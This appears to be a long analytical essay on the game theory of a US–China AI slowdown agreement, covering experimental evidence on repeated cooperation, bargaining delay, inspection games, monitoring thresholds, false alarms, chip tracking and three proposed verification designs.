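People can also cheat when cheating leaves them worse off, or fail to cooperate when cooperation would last. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 2,415 people, 157,170 choices and 32 combinations of payoffs and the probability that the game continued. In the repeated games, participants faced the same partner throughout, and a random draw after each round decided whether the game continued. When a game ended, they started another, usually with someone else.

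By their seventh game, 49% of participants cooperated in the first round when the grim-trigger condition held, compared with 14% when it did not. So the condition matters, but about half of participants defected in the first round even when it held.

One reason is that the condition leaves out S. It assumes that the other side will start by complying, and a participant who doubts this also has to think about the cost of being the only one to hold back. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a stricter test, risk dominance, which asks whether someone would still cooperate if they thought the other player was equally likely to use a grim trigger or to defect always. In the letters used here, it requires

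δ ≥ (T − C + R − S)/(T − S).

Under the stricter test, the baseline threshold rises from 0.32 to 0.42. If a government thought that holding back alone would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 0.6, the threshold would be 0.71, although the grim-trigger condition would not change. Where cooperation passed the stricter test, 56% of players opened their seventh game by cooperating, compared with 16% where it did not.

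Even this test leaves a lot unexplained. Two experiments passed it with the same continuation probability of 0.875, but 86% cooperated in one and only about a third in the other, where a lone cooperator lost far more. Making it less dangerous to comply alone could therefore help an agreement as much as making cheating less profitable.

Experience also had a large effect. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising the continuation probability from about 0.1 to 0.9 increases opening-round cooperation from 49% to 62% in a participant's first game, and from 20% to 81% by the fifteenth. This is worrying for AI because governments would be playing their first game, when the prospect of future rounds affects people's choices least.

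The evidence on end dates mostly supports the theory. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* compared games that ended at random with games of a fixed length, and found more cooperation in the random ones even when the expected length was the same. An experiment on contributions to a shared fund found no such difference on average, but contributions fell more sharply as a known end approached.

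All of the participants in these experiments played for modest sums, and none could win so decisively that the next round stopped mattering. The experiments are better evidence of how people respond to threats and doubts than of how often an agreement to slow AI would hold.

### Patience also makes bargaining harder

Parties are more likely to keep an agreement when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, but Fearon argues that this expectation can also delay their reaching one. In his model, two states first choose between two deals and then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the one they choose. Each prefers a different deal, so each holds out, hoping the other will give way, and both are worse off without an agreement in the meantime. The longer they expect the deal to last, the more each would gain from better terms and the longer it is willing to wait. Parties negotiating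 an AI slowdown might hold out over where to set a compute cap or when to start a freeze.

In Fearon's example, the better deal is worth 20% more to a state than the worse one, and both states discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest equilibrium, they have a 63% chance of agreeing within a year. By the same formula, halving the discount rate to 5% lowers that chance to 39% and doubles the average delay to two years. Doubling the harm from having no agreement halves the delay, so governments that feared a race more should settle sooner.

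States also settle sooner if the gains from cooperating will last only a short time. A five-year slowdown may therefore be easier to sign than a permanent one, but a fixed term brings back the last-round problem. A renewable term might reduce both problems if the parties negotiated each renewal well before the current term ended.

The model allows only two deals, but real negotiators can compromise between them. Models that include compromise offers usually predict immediate agreement when both sides know each other's position. Without that knowledge, long standoffs are possible again, because a side can hold out to show that it needs the deal less.

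Fearon notes that studies of talks on arms, trade and finance often find that states got stuck on the terms, with little sign that they feared cheating. But this may be because states rarely bargain seriously over agreements they don't expect to be able to enforce. They may instead avoid talks, discuss how monitoring might work, or sign something vague. The dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed to in September 2026 would fit that pattern, though they would also be consistent with both governments preferring to race.

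## How much monitoring is enough to deter cheating

The threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the other side would learn of the cheating in time. No monitoring system can guarantee that, but monitoring can still deter cheating if it makes timely detection likely enough that each side expects to do at least as well by complying as by cheating.

### The deterrence condition

Gan models a single round of decisions. The two countries first agree how intensively to monitor, and each pays for it. Each then either keeps to the pause or advances in secret. If only one advances, evidence of this turns up at random, an average of m times a month. If the complying country finds evidence within its response window of w months, it restarts its own programme and both countries get R. Otherwise the cheat gets T.

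The chance that nothing turns up in w months is e^(−mw), so the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat can expect

e^(−mw) × T + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R.

Complying pays C, which is at least as good if e^(−mw) × (T − R) ≤ C − R. Taking logarithms gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln((T − R)/(C − R)) / w.

At the baseline payoffs, the logarithm is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383. With a 12-month window, the countries need 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. This is surprisingly lax monitoring, with an average wait of 31 months for a finding and only a 32% chance of one within the window. Even so, cheating would be worth 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 = 2.5, the same as complying. Halving the window would double the rate of findings needed.

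The condition for deterrence depends on the payoffs of whoever is tempted to cheat, which inspectors can't observe. Deterring the government described earlier, which puts the risk of catastrophe at 5% whatever anyone does, takes a 68% chance of timely detection and three times as much monitoring as the baseline. Under a system designed for the baseline, that government would cheat, because it would value cheating at about 3.35 and complying at 2.65.

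Some of Gan's simplifications make deterrence look easier than it would be. Gan assumes that a finding on the last day of the window restores R in full, even though the cheat has had almost a year's head start by then. Gan also leaves out discounting, which would make a late finding hurt the cheat less. On the other hand, Gan assumes that a cheat who is caught faces nothing worse than a race, and a harsher response would reduce the monitoring needed.

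### What the parties would pay for

At the minimum level of monitoring, a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. If deterrence works, nobody attempts one. But a country that complied while its rival attempted a breakout could expect a payoff of only about 0.73, so it may not want its security to depend on an estimate of its rival's payoffs. It could instead insist that a breakout have at most a probability β of succeeding, which requires m to be at least ln(1/β)/w.

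A stricter standard costs more. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27m for each country. The table shows what different standards would cost with a 12-month window.

| Chance that a breakout succeeds | Findings needed per month | Cost to each country | Payoff from complying, after the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68% | 0.032 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 58% | 0.046 | 1.24 | 1.26 |
| 51% | 0.056 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
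| 25% | 0.116 | 3.12 | −0.62 |
| 10% | 0.192 | 5.18 | −2.68 |

A country that refuses the agreement gets R, which is 1.0, so neither country would accept more monitoring than the third row shows. In general, m can be at most (C − R) divided by the cost per unit of monitoring, or 1.5/27 here. At that cost, no voluntary agreement could reduce a breakout's chance of success below 51%. Reducing it to 10% would require the cost per unit to fall by about 71%.

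The 58% row uses the stricter test that Dal Bó and Fréchette used. A country that thinks its rival is equally likely to comply or race would still race at the minimum level of monitoring. It would comply only if the chance of timely detection rose to 42%, which is feasible here. Both countries racing remains an equilibrium at any level of monitoring.

Deterring cheating takes at least 0.383/w findings a month, where w is the window in months, and the countries will pay for at most 0.0556. The two rates are equal when w is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is any shorter, inspectors may still be able to deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it. Halving the cost of monitoring lowers the critical window to 3.45 months. Doubling the cost raises it to 13.8 months, which rules out an agreement that starts with a 12-month window. Gan expects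 the window to shrink during a pause as compute grows, so a window that starts above the critical length could later fall below it.

The critical window is about 52 months for the government that doubts the danger. Gan's formula counts only the resources used for monitoring. Inspections can also reveal military or commercial secrets, and a country worried about this would accept less monitoring than the formula suggests.

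### Keeping the inspectors inspecting

Game theorists have worked on this problem since the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned some of the first studies. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a model of an inspector checking whether someone who may want to break a rule is obeying it. In the simplest version described in *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004), a state gains d if it gets away with a violation and loses b if it is caught. It complies if its chance of escaping detection is below b/(b + d). At Gan's baseline, d is T − C, or 0.7, and b is C − R, or 1.5, so the threshold is again 68%. Gan adds a response window and a price to this model.

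Inspection games also model the inspector's incentive to inspect. Avenhaus illustrates this with ticket checks on Munich's public transport. Suppose a fare is €3, the fine is €60 and each check costs €1.50. If every passenger paid, the operator would save money by not checking, but passengers would then stop paying. In equilibrium, inspectors check 5% of passengers (the fare divided by the fine) and 2.5% travel without paying (the cost of a check divided by the fine). A transport operator can tolerate some fare dodging, but one successful AI breakout might end the arrangement.

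A similar problem arises in arms control if inspectors sometimes raise false alarms. An inspector who is sure that a state is complying gains nothing from another visit and risks an embarrassing false alarm. The inspector would therefore stop inspecting, which would give the state a reason to cheat. In Avenhaus's solution, the inspector commits publicly and credibly to inspecting and announces in advance how sensitive its alarms will be. The state's best response is then to comply. In Gan's model, countries make this commitment by paying for monitoring before they choose what to do. In a real agreement, the inspection budget could look wasteful after several quiet years, so it would be safer to fix the inspections in the terms than to decide on them every year.

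Inspections also deter more for the same effort when the inspected state can't observe them. In another of Avenhaus's models, a thorough inspection at the end of the year catches any violation, and one lighter inspection during the year may catch it sooner. The state gains more the longer it cheats, but is penalized when caught. If the lighter inspection never misses a violation or raises a false alarm, and the state can see when it happens, the inspector does best to come halfway through the year. The state can then cheat for six months, starting either on the first day or as soon as the inspector leaves, so deterring it takes a penalty greater than half the gain from a full year of cheating. If the state can't tell whether the inspection has happened yet, a penalty of about 37% of that full-year gain is enough.

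### How much cheating matters, and how soon

Inspectors also need to know how large a violation they have to catch. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its glossary defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be ruled out. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

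The agency also estimates conversion time, the time a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a weapon. Its estimates are 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The IAEA's 2001 glossary based its targets for timely detection on these estimates. Inspectors aimed to detect a diversion within one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material if it was irradiated, and a year for material that needed further enrichment or irradiation. So even if inspectors met their target, they might discover missing plutonium metal weeks after a state had finished the parts, though the state would still have to assemble the weapon.

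The 2001 glossary used two standard detection probabilities, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"). The higher standard takes much more work. Suppose a store holds 100 containers, each with 2 kg of plutonium. A state would have to empty at least four of them to obtain a significant quantity. If measurements are perfect, inspectors using the IAEA's sampling formula would need to check 6 containers for a 20% chance of finding an empty one, 10 for the 32% in Gan's example, and 44 for a 90% chance. To be certain of finding one, they would have to check 97.

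In an AI agreement, the response window would correspond to conversion time. A significant quantity would be harder to define. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, but the parties would have to keep lowering a compute figure as algorithms improved, as they would a cap on training runs. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) starts from an IAEA framework and rates possible methods partly on how likely they are to detect a violation quickly and how often they would raise false alarms. The probabilities that matter for deterrence are still uncertain because most of the methods need years of research, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024).

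### What an alarm is worth

Gan assumes that every finding is true. Real evidence would often be ambiguous, such as an unexplained rise in a data centre's power use or a tip from a source with a grudge. Suppose a country has a 5% chance of cheating in a given year. Monitoring has a 32% chance of raising an alarm if the country cheats, and a 5% chance of raising a false alarm if it doesn't.

In a thousand such years, the country would cheat in 50, and inspectors would raise the alarm in 16 of them. They would also raise it in about 47.5 of the 950 honest years. Only 16 of the 63.5 alarms, or about 25%, would be correct. A year without an alarm would lower the chance that the country is cheating only from 5% to 3.6%.

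| Chance of detecting cheating | Chance of a false alarm in an honest year | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 32% | 5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5% | 49% |
| 32% | 1% | 63% |
| 90% | 1% | 83% |

Reducing false alarms from 5% to 1% makes an alarm more believable than raising detection from 32% to 90% does, because honest years are much more common than years with cheating. Successful deterrence makes alarms less believable because it makes cheating rarer. If the country cheated in only 1% of years, the figure in the first row would fall to 6%.

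At the baseline payoffs, a country that sees an alarm should restart its programme only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is cheating. Below that, the risk of destroying a working agreement outweighs the risk of being left behind. A government that rated holding back alone at −2 instead of 0.6 would restart if it were at least 33% sure. Neither government would act on an alarm with a 25% chance of being true. But a potential cheat that knows nobody will act on an alarm is not deterred by the 32% chance of detection.

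One solution is to treat the alarm as a reason to investigate. The IAEA similarly looks for an innocent explanation when its records don't match, before it concludes that material is missing. If a second, independent check only as accurate as the first also raised an alarm, the chance of cheating would rise from 25% to 68%. An alarm from a thorough check, with 90% detection and 1% false alarms, would raise it to 97%, enough for either government to act. But the investigation has to finish within the response window, and the suspect has a strong incentive to delay it.

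Inspectors could also demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more cheating. If measurement errors follow a bell curve, cutting false alarms from 5% to 1% this way would reduce detection from 32% to about 13%, too low to deter a country with the baseline payoffs. Keeping detection at 32% would take about two and a half times as many independent measurements. The IAEA's standard has become stricter, at least on paper. Its 2001 glossary puts the usual false alarm probability at 5% or less, while the current one gives 1% as an example.

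### Punishing when nobody has cheated

Sometimes the parties must respond to an alarm before they can tell what it means. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies this problem in a cartel, a group of firms that agree to restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others produce. A low price could mean that someone has cheated or that demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time and then cooperate again.

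A firm that produces more than its share earns more now, but makes the price more likely to fall below the trigger. If the firms choose the trigger and the length of the punishment well, the extra risk cancels out the extra profit and nobody cheats. Punishments still happen because weak demand sometimes pushes the price below the trigger. Each firm can work out that the others had no reason to cheat, so they all know that weak demand caused the low price. They have to carry out the punishment anyway, because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices that seemed innocent.

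In Green and Porter's numerical example, the price has a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a punishment, which lasts ten weeks. This happens about once a year, so the firms spend a fifth of their time competing. The figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel in the 1880s. The price wars sustained the cartel by deterring cheating, though an observer might take each one as a sign that the cartel was failing.

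A slowdown agreement with noisy monitoring might likewise need occasional suspensions even if everyone complied, which would make complying less attractive. Suppose that in Gan's example there is a 5% chance during the 12-month window that a false alarm sends both countries back to racing. The chance of detection needed for deterrence rises from 32% to 35%, and the payoff from complying, after monitoring costs, falls from 1.64 to 1.45. Once the chance of a false alarm passes about 16%, the countries would be better off without the agreement. The real limit is probably lower, because this calculation assumes that more monitoring wouldn't produce more false alarms, and it probably would.

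An AI race would also be harder to reverse than a price war. Firms can cut output again after ten weeks, but countries can't easily unlearn what they discovered in ten weeks of racing. Each false alarm would leave both countries closer to the capabilities they had agreed to avoid, and one might use the suspension to develop them. This is a strong reason not to make a full return to racing the first response to an ambiguous alarm. Inspectors may also be able to trace the problem to a particular country or data centre, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model can only punish everyone.

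Their model also requires all firms to see the same price, so they all know when a punishment starts and ends. Much of the evidence about secret AI work might come from spies, and a government might refuse to share it for fear of exposing its sources. If it restarted its own programme because of that evidence, an innocent rival would see only a country breaking the agreement. Gan's model avoids this problem by making every finding public. In practice, evidence both sides can examine may help an agreement more than better evidence that only one of them has.

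## What inspectors could check in an AI slowdown

Inspectors in an AI slowdown would check that known AI chips do only permitted work and that nobody has a large stock of undeclared ones. Searching for undeclared chips is harder. No single record can prove that there have been no violations, although one forbidden training run is enough to prove that there has been one. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof.

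A government can gather some evidence alone, for instance with satellites. For the rest, it needs the other country to admit inspectors, or both sides to agree on rules for hardware. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods into these three groups.

### Following the chips

New chips are the easiest to track. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could count chips as they left the factory and follow them to a registered data centre. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to work with today's supply chain and think a secret factory for frontier chips will remain infeasible for the next few years. China would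 also have to open its chip factories to inspectors.

Chips already in use are a bigger problem. Outside researchers have matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough ceiling on the size of a secret cluster, though many of those chips probably belong to small companies with nothing to hide.

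Existing records of where AI chips are have serious gaps. Between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips may have been smuggled into China in 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National* (2025). Chinese companies may also have bought chips through foreign subsidiaries, and FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, says it is unclear how many. An agreement could give both governments the chipmakers' full sales records, but those would not show where smugglers took the chips.

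Inspectors can count the chips at a declared data centre and set up cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart note that this could start immediately. Inspectors would need to visit less often if chips reported their own location, but the chips probably need better security first, so that a government can't fake the reports.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Satellites can find large data centres without anyone's permission. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, an open database, tracks their growth with satellite images and building permits. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check, because permits and company publications are not reliable enough alone. But Epoch AI's work, which targets large sites, had located only 15% of the world's frontier chips when Koopmanschap and Barten wrote.

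Smaller sites are much harder to recognise. The table gives their size in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip that cost about $30,000 in 2025. The last two columns show how long a training run of a given size would take on each cluster, assuming each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second (about 40% of an H100's rated speed).

| H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from above | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^27 operations |
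|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers unusual for a building this size | 3 days | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 79 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | Centuries |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on one automated classifier, which recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its test and missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody in the test was trying to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could keep clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret.

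How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the limit on training runs. Two proposals ban only runs above 10^27 operations, which would take a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips eight years. If the limit is 10^24, a cluster too small for satellites to pick out could exceed it in a month. But a run that just exceeds such a low limit may still be far from dangerous.

Inspectors could also check electricity records, since data centres draw power at a steady rate day and night, unlike most shops and offices. But paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and inspectors would need the local utility's cooperation. A data centre that draws less than about 1 MW is hard to pick out from the many ordinary customers of similar size.

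### Checking what the chips are doing

Counting chips doesn't reveal how their owners use them. One way to check is for the operator to record what each chip did and show that the chip-hours left unaccounted for are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors can confirm a sample of the records by rerunning part of each job on hardware they trust and comparing the results.

Inspectors can catch a forbidden run by checking a small sample of steps. Suppose the run takes 100,000 steps over 100 days, and inspectors rerun one step in every thousand, chosen at random. They would test about one forbidden step a day. If every such test exposed the run, they would have a 63% chance of catching it on the first day and a 95% chance within three days.

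Inspectors could also limit the connections between chips. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange big updates to the model, while a chip that answers customers' questions mostly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, for example, 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Such groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently join a large run. The limits might have to tighten as researchers develop ways to train with less communication between chips.

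These methods are still at the pilot stage. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026) describes a trial of rerunning on a single rack of Nvidia chips and a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes the results, including failures. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by someone who helped write that plan, estimates that the technology could be ready in one to two years. Even if it is, it will provide no information about chips that inspectors haven't found.

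### What people can reveal

Human inspectors can fill many of these gaps now. They can examine the equipment, read the logs and ask an engineer what a particular job was for. Their main limitation is that they see only the sites and records their hosts let them see.

Interviews and whistleblowers can point inspectors to places they didn't know about. Governments could set up protected channels for whistleblowers immediately, and relatively few people would need to know about these channels. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. If some of them suddenly stopped publishing or changed jobs, inspectors could ask why.

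How soon a hidden project was exposed might depend on how many people worked on it. If each person had a 0.5% chance per year of telling someone who could act on it, a project with 200 people would have a 63% chance of exposure within a year. A project with 50 people would have only a 22% chance, and exposure would take four years on average. The 0.5% figure is invented, and a state could make it much lower by choosing loyal staff and threatening their families. Automating research would also weaken this check, because a secret project would need fewer people.

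Spies and intercepted messages can provide information from places inspectors can't reach, and governments already use both. But intelligence is often hard to share and can be wrong. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a draft design for a monitoring system, cites the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence.

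### Why research and post-training are harder to check

A large training run needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, so inspectors have a lot to look for. Post-training, the further training that makes a raw model useful, needs much less computing. For example, the model might attempt many programming problems and have what works reinforced. The MIRI proposal bans post-training above 10^23 operations, a tenth of its limit for whole training runs. A cluster of 100 H100s could reach that limit in a month.

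Much of post-training consists of a model producing answers, so from outside it can look like serving customers. Developers also post-train models for harmless reasons, such as making them refuse dangerous requests. To tell permitted from forbidden post-training, inspectors would have to examine the training data and test how much the model's abilities had changed.

Algorithmic research can be even harder to detect. A better training method might start as a few lines of code tested on a handful of chips. A better method also makes hidden chips more valuable and weakens a fixed cap on training runs, because it gets more capability from the same amount of computing power.

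Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers. They would also allow only approved methods in medium-sized training runs, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Checking methods could catch a developer who used a forbidden discovery in a monitored run, but not one who used it in a secret project or held it back until the agreement ended.

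Publishing research would make violations easier to notice, but it would also give new ideas to anyone with hidden chips. In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader raised a similar objection to Plan A and argued that it should restrict the spread of new methods. One reply was that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if officials from both countries sat in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of any very efficient method and could use it in secret. Because such methods could reach hidden projects whether or not they were published, an agreement would also have to slow their discovery.

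### Three designs for inspection

The MIRI treaty, Plan A and whole-lab inspection each rely on a different part of this evidence. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) introduced whole-lab inspection, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's leading AI companies.

| | MIRI treaty (November 2025) | Plan A (July 2026) | Whole-lab inspection (August 2026) |
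|---|---|---|---|
| Main limit | No training above 10^24 operations; approval and monitoring from 10^22 | A shared ceiling on capability that both countries raise together, then a pause | Governments choose, for example limits on automated research and post-training |
| Chips | Any group above 16 H100-equivalents must be in a monitored site | Nearly all move to jointly audited data centres | Inspectors compare declared chips with production and sales records |
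| Research | Bans on dangerous work | Open to everyone | Open to inspectors |
| Readiness | Inspectors first, monitoring built into chips later | Monitoring equipment one to two years away | Existing company records and human inspectors |

The limit of 16 chips in the MIRI treaty is low enough that a developer could do little harm with a cluster outside the system. Sixteen H100s, which cost only about $500,000 in 2025, would take five years to complete a banned run at the speed assumed above, though they could reach 10^22 operations, where monitoring begins, in about 18 days. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Some existing models already exceed the threshold for the ban, including DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train.

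The low limits make the treaty more cautious but harder to enforce. Inspectors would have to find and monitor groups of chips far too small for satellites to detect, including many at universities and ordinary businesses. Scher and colleagues think their design would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. Because small sites are so hard to find, their claim seems optimistic if it means catching every breach, but more plausible if it means preventing anyone from getting close to superintelligence.

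Plan A accepts that some chips will stay hidden and tries to make them matter less. According to Astral Codex Ten, it expects the United States and China to find 98.5% of existing chips, and estimates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The 1.5% figure is slightly above the plan's published range for hidden compute, 0.1% to 1.4%. That range assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out the plan competently, and that the United States finds no unambiguous evidence of the diversion.

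With 1.5% of the world's compute, a secret project would take about 66 days to do as many operations as all the other chips do in one day. With 5%, or roughly a million of today's chips, it would take 19 days. The hidden share would shrink as the monitored countries built more data centres, which is one reason Plan A lets compute expand while slowing algorithmic progress. It would not shrink in this way under a treaty that also capped chip production.

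The estimate of more than a decade is for how long a secret project would need, not how soon it would be found. The planners think discovery is very likely but don't depend on it. If they are right about the decade, monitoring can be much less sensitive. By Gan's formula, deterring cheating with a ten-year response window takes a tenth as many findings per month as with a one-year window. But a secret project could move much faster if it discovered or stole a more efficient method.

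Plan A's demand for openness is likely to be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the equipment. In an interview by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. Under Plan A, anyone could see what AI researchers see, including training code and results, though model weights and customer data would stay protected. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a researcher who evaluates AI companies, notes that this would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead.

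Whole-lab inspection would give inspectors, and no other outsiders, read-only access to a lab's messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. To enforce a limit on automated research, they might review the jobs that used the most compute and cap how long AI systems could work without a person. They could also test models before and after post-training, and allow training for approved purposes such as medicine.

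This is the best of the three designs for checking post-training in the near term, because inspectors could ask about a suspicious job instead of trying to infer its purpose from power use. Broad access also helps them notice problems that nobody thought to ask about. Planned Obsolescence describes how outside evaluators today have to justify each question to a company in advance, which leaves them little chance of finding anything unexpected.

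AI Frontiers is less convincing on whether the logs would be complete. Read-only access to a company's logs helps only if the company logs everything, so inspectors would still have to account for its chip-hours. They might also use AI to search the huge volume of records. AI Frontiers suggests that they could use the company's own AI agents, but a company with something to hide could tamper with those, so outside systems would be safer. A government determined to cheat could do the work in a secret military laboratory, and inspectors would again depend on chip records and intelligence to find it.

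### What inspection gives away

A country could refuse inspection even if it intended to comply. Coe and Vaynman (2020), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that monitoring has to reveal enough to assure a rival that the country is complying, but not so much that it threatens the country's security. If reassuring the rival takes more transparency than the country can safely allow, the two can't reach a deal, even if both would be better off without the arms race. The Belfer Center's *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, a summary of a talk by Vaynman, adds that the information used to verify compliance can also reveal other capabilities or military targets.

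In Gan's example, with just enough monitoring to deter cheating, complying is worth 0.64 more to each country than racing. A country would rather race if it thought inspection would expose secrets or weaknesses worth more than that.

AI inspections could expose training methods, which are commercially valuable and could help a rival catch up. They could also expose records of how customers use a model, which might include military or intelligence work. A register of every large data centre would show an enemy what to bomb and where to look for weaknesses in security.

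Inspectors could check an operator's claims without seeing the underlying data. In the draft monitoring system, devices on a data centre's cables would record its traffic and give inspectors only hashes, short digital fingerprints that commit the operator to the records without revealing them. Later, inspectors would pick some fingerprints at random, and the operator would load the matching records onto computers in a sealed, offline room. Those computers would check the records against the fingerprints, test whether the work was permitted and release only an answer in a format that both sides had agreed on.

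This would protect trade secrets and customer data if it worked, and random selection would make even occasional cheating risky. But guards and inspectors would still have to make sure that nobody had tampered with the wiring, so the system would do little to hide a site's location or layout. A software fault could also cause a mismatch, so the draft calls for tests to identify common false alarms and agreed steps for investigating other mismatches. The goal is equipment that could be installed in existing data centres within months, but the design is still at an early stage.

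AI Frontiers makes a different argument, that inspection would give away little because the secrets already leak. Employees change jobs and publish their work, and spies can recruit insiders or break into networks. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* covers one theft of intellectual property from a leading American company's data centre. Keeping out the most capable states would be very difficult, since their cyber-espionage organisations can have over 1,000 staff, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*

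The leak argument is strong for general research ideas, which are hard to contain for long, but weaker for model weights, military uses and flaws in a data centre's defences. A spy may get some of these, but an inspector with broad access could get more, sooner and with less risk. One reported theft also doesn't show that China already knows most of what American companies know. And a country that expected to improve its security would value its remaining secrets more than the argument suggests.

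AI Frontiers suggests that whole-lab inspection could give countries time to develop better verification technology. Inspectors might then give up some access as privacy-preserving checks proved reliable. But countries would have to reveal the most at the start, when they had the least reason to trust each other. They could reveal less by keeping model weights, customer records and military work off limits at first, but inspectors would then need another way to confirm that nobody was using those exemptions to hide frontier training.

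## Time to respond, and the fear of a rival moving first

So far the response window has been an assumption, usually 12 months. In practice it would depend on how fast a secret programme could move. A programme that started two years into a pause could move faster than one that started on the first day, so an agreement can weaken even while everyone complies with it.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

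Gan measures the window for responding by catch-up time, the time a follower needs to reach the level at which a leader has stopped. In the main example, the leader stops once its AI can automate machine-learning engineering. The follower is six months behind at that point, but needs 12 months to catch up if it keeps going.

It takes longer because the follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up methods the leader has developed, which Gan calls diffusion. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first, but it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it contributes less as the gap narrows. In a simplified version of the model, where the follower's own research runs at a steady speed, the follower closes about 16% of the original gap in the first month and less than 4% in the twelfth.

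The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which goes faster with more compute. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, even during the pause, and that this doubles research capacity every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause therefore has twice the research capacity to close the same gap.

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings needed per month | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs |
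|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Their preference changes at month 18.9, when catch-up time falls below the critical window of 6.89 months. Plan A's five-year pause would last more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

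A detection standard set on the first day could also become too slow. Inspectors who took ten months to find a breach would be in time if the follower cheated at the start, but if it began cheating a year later, it would draw level before they found the breach. Comparing the two countries' best systems would not reveal this problem in advance, because the gap between them would not have changed.

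### What moves the date

| Change from the baseline | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Compute doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower relies less on diffusion (41% of its initial progress) | 2.5 |
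| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

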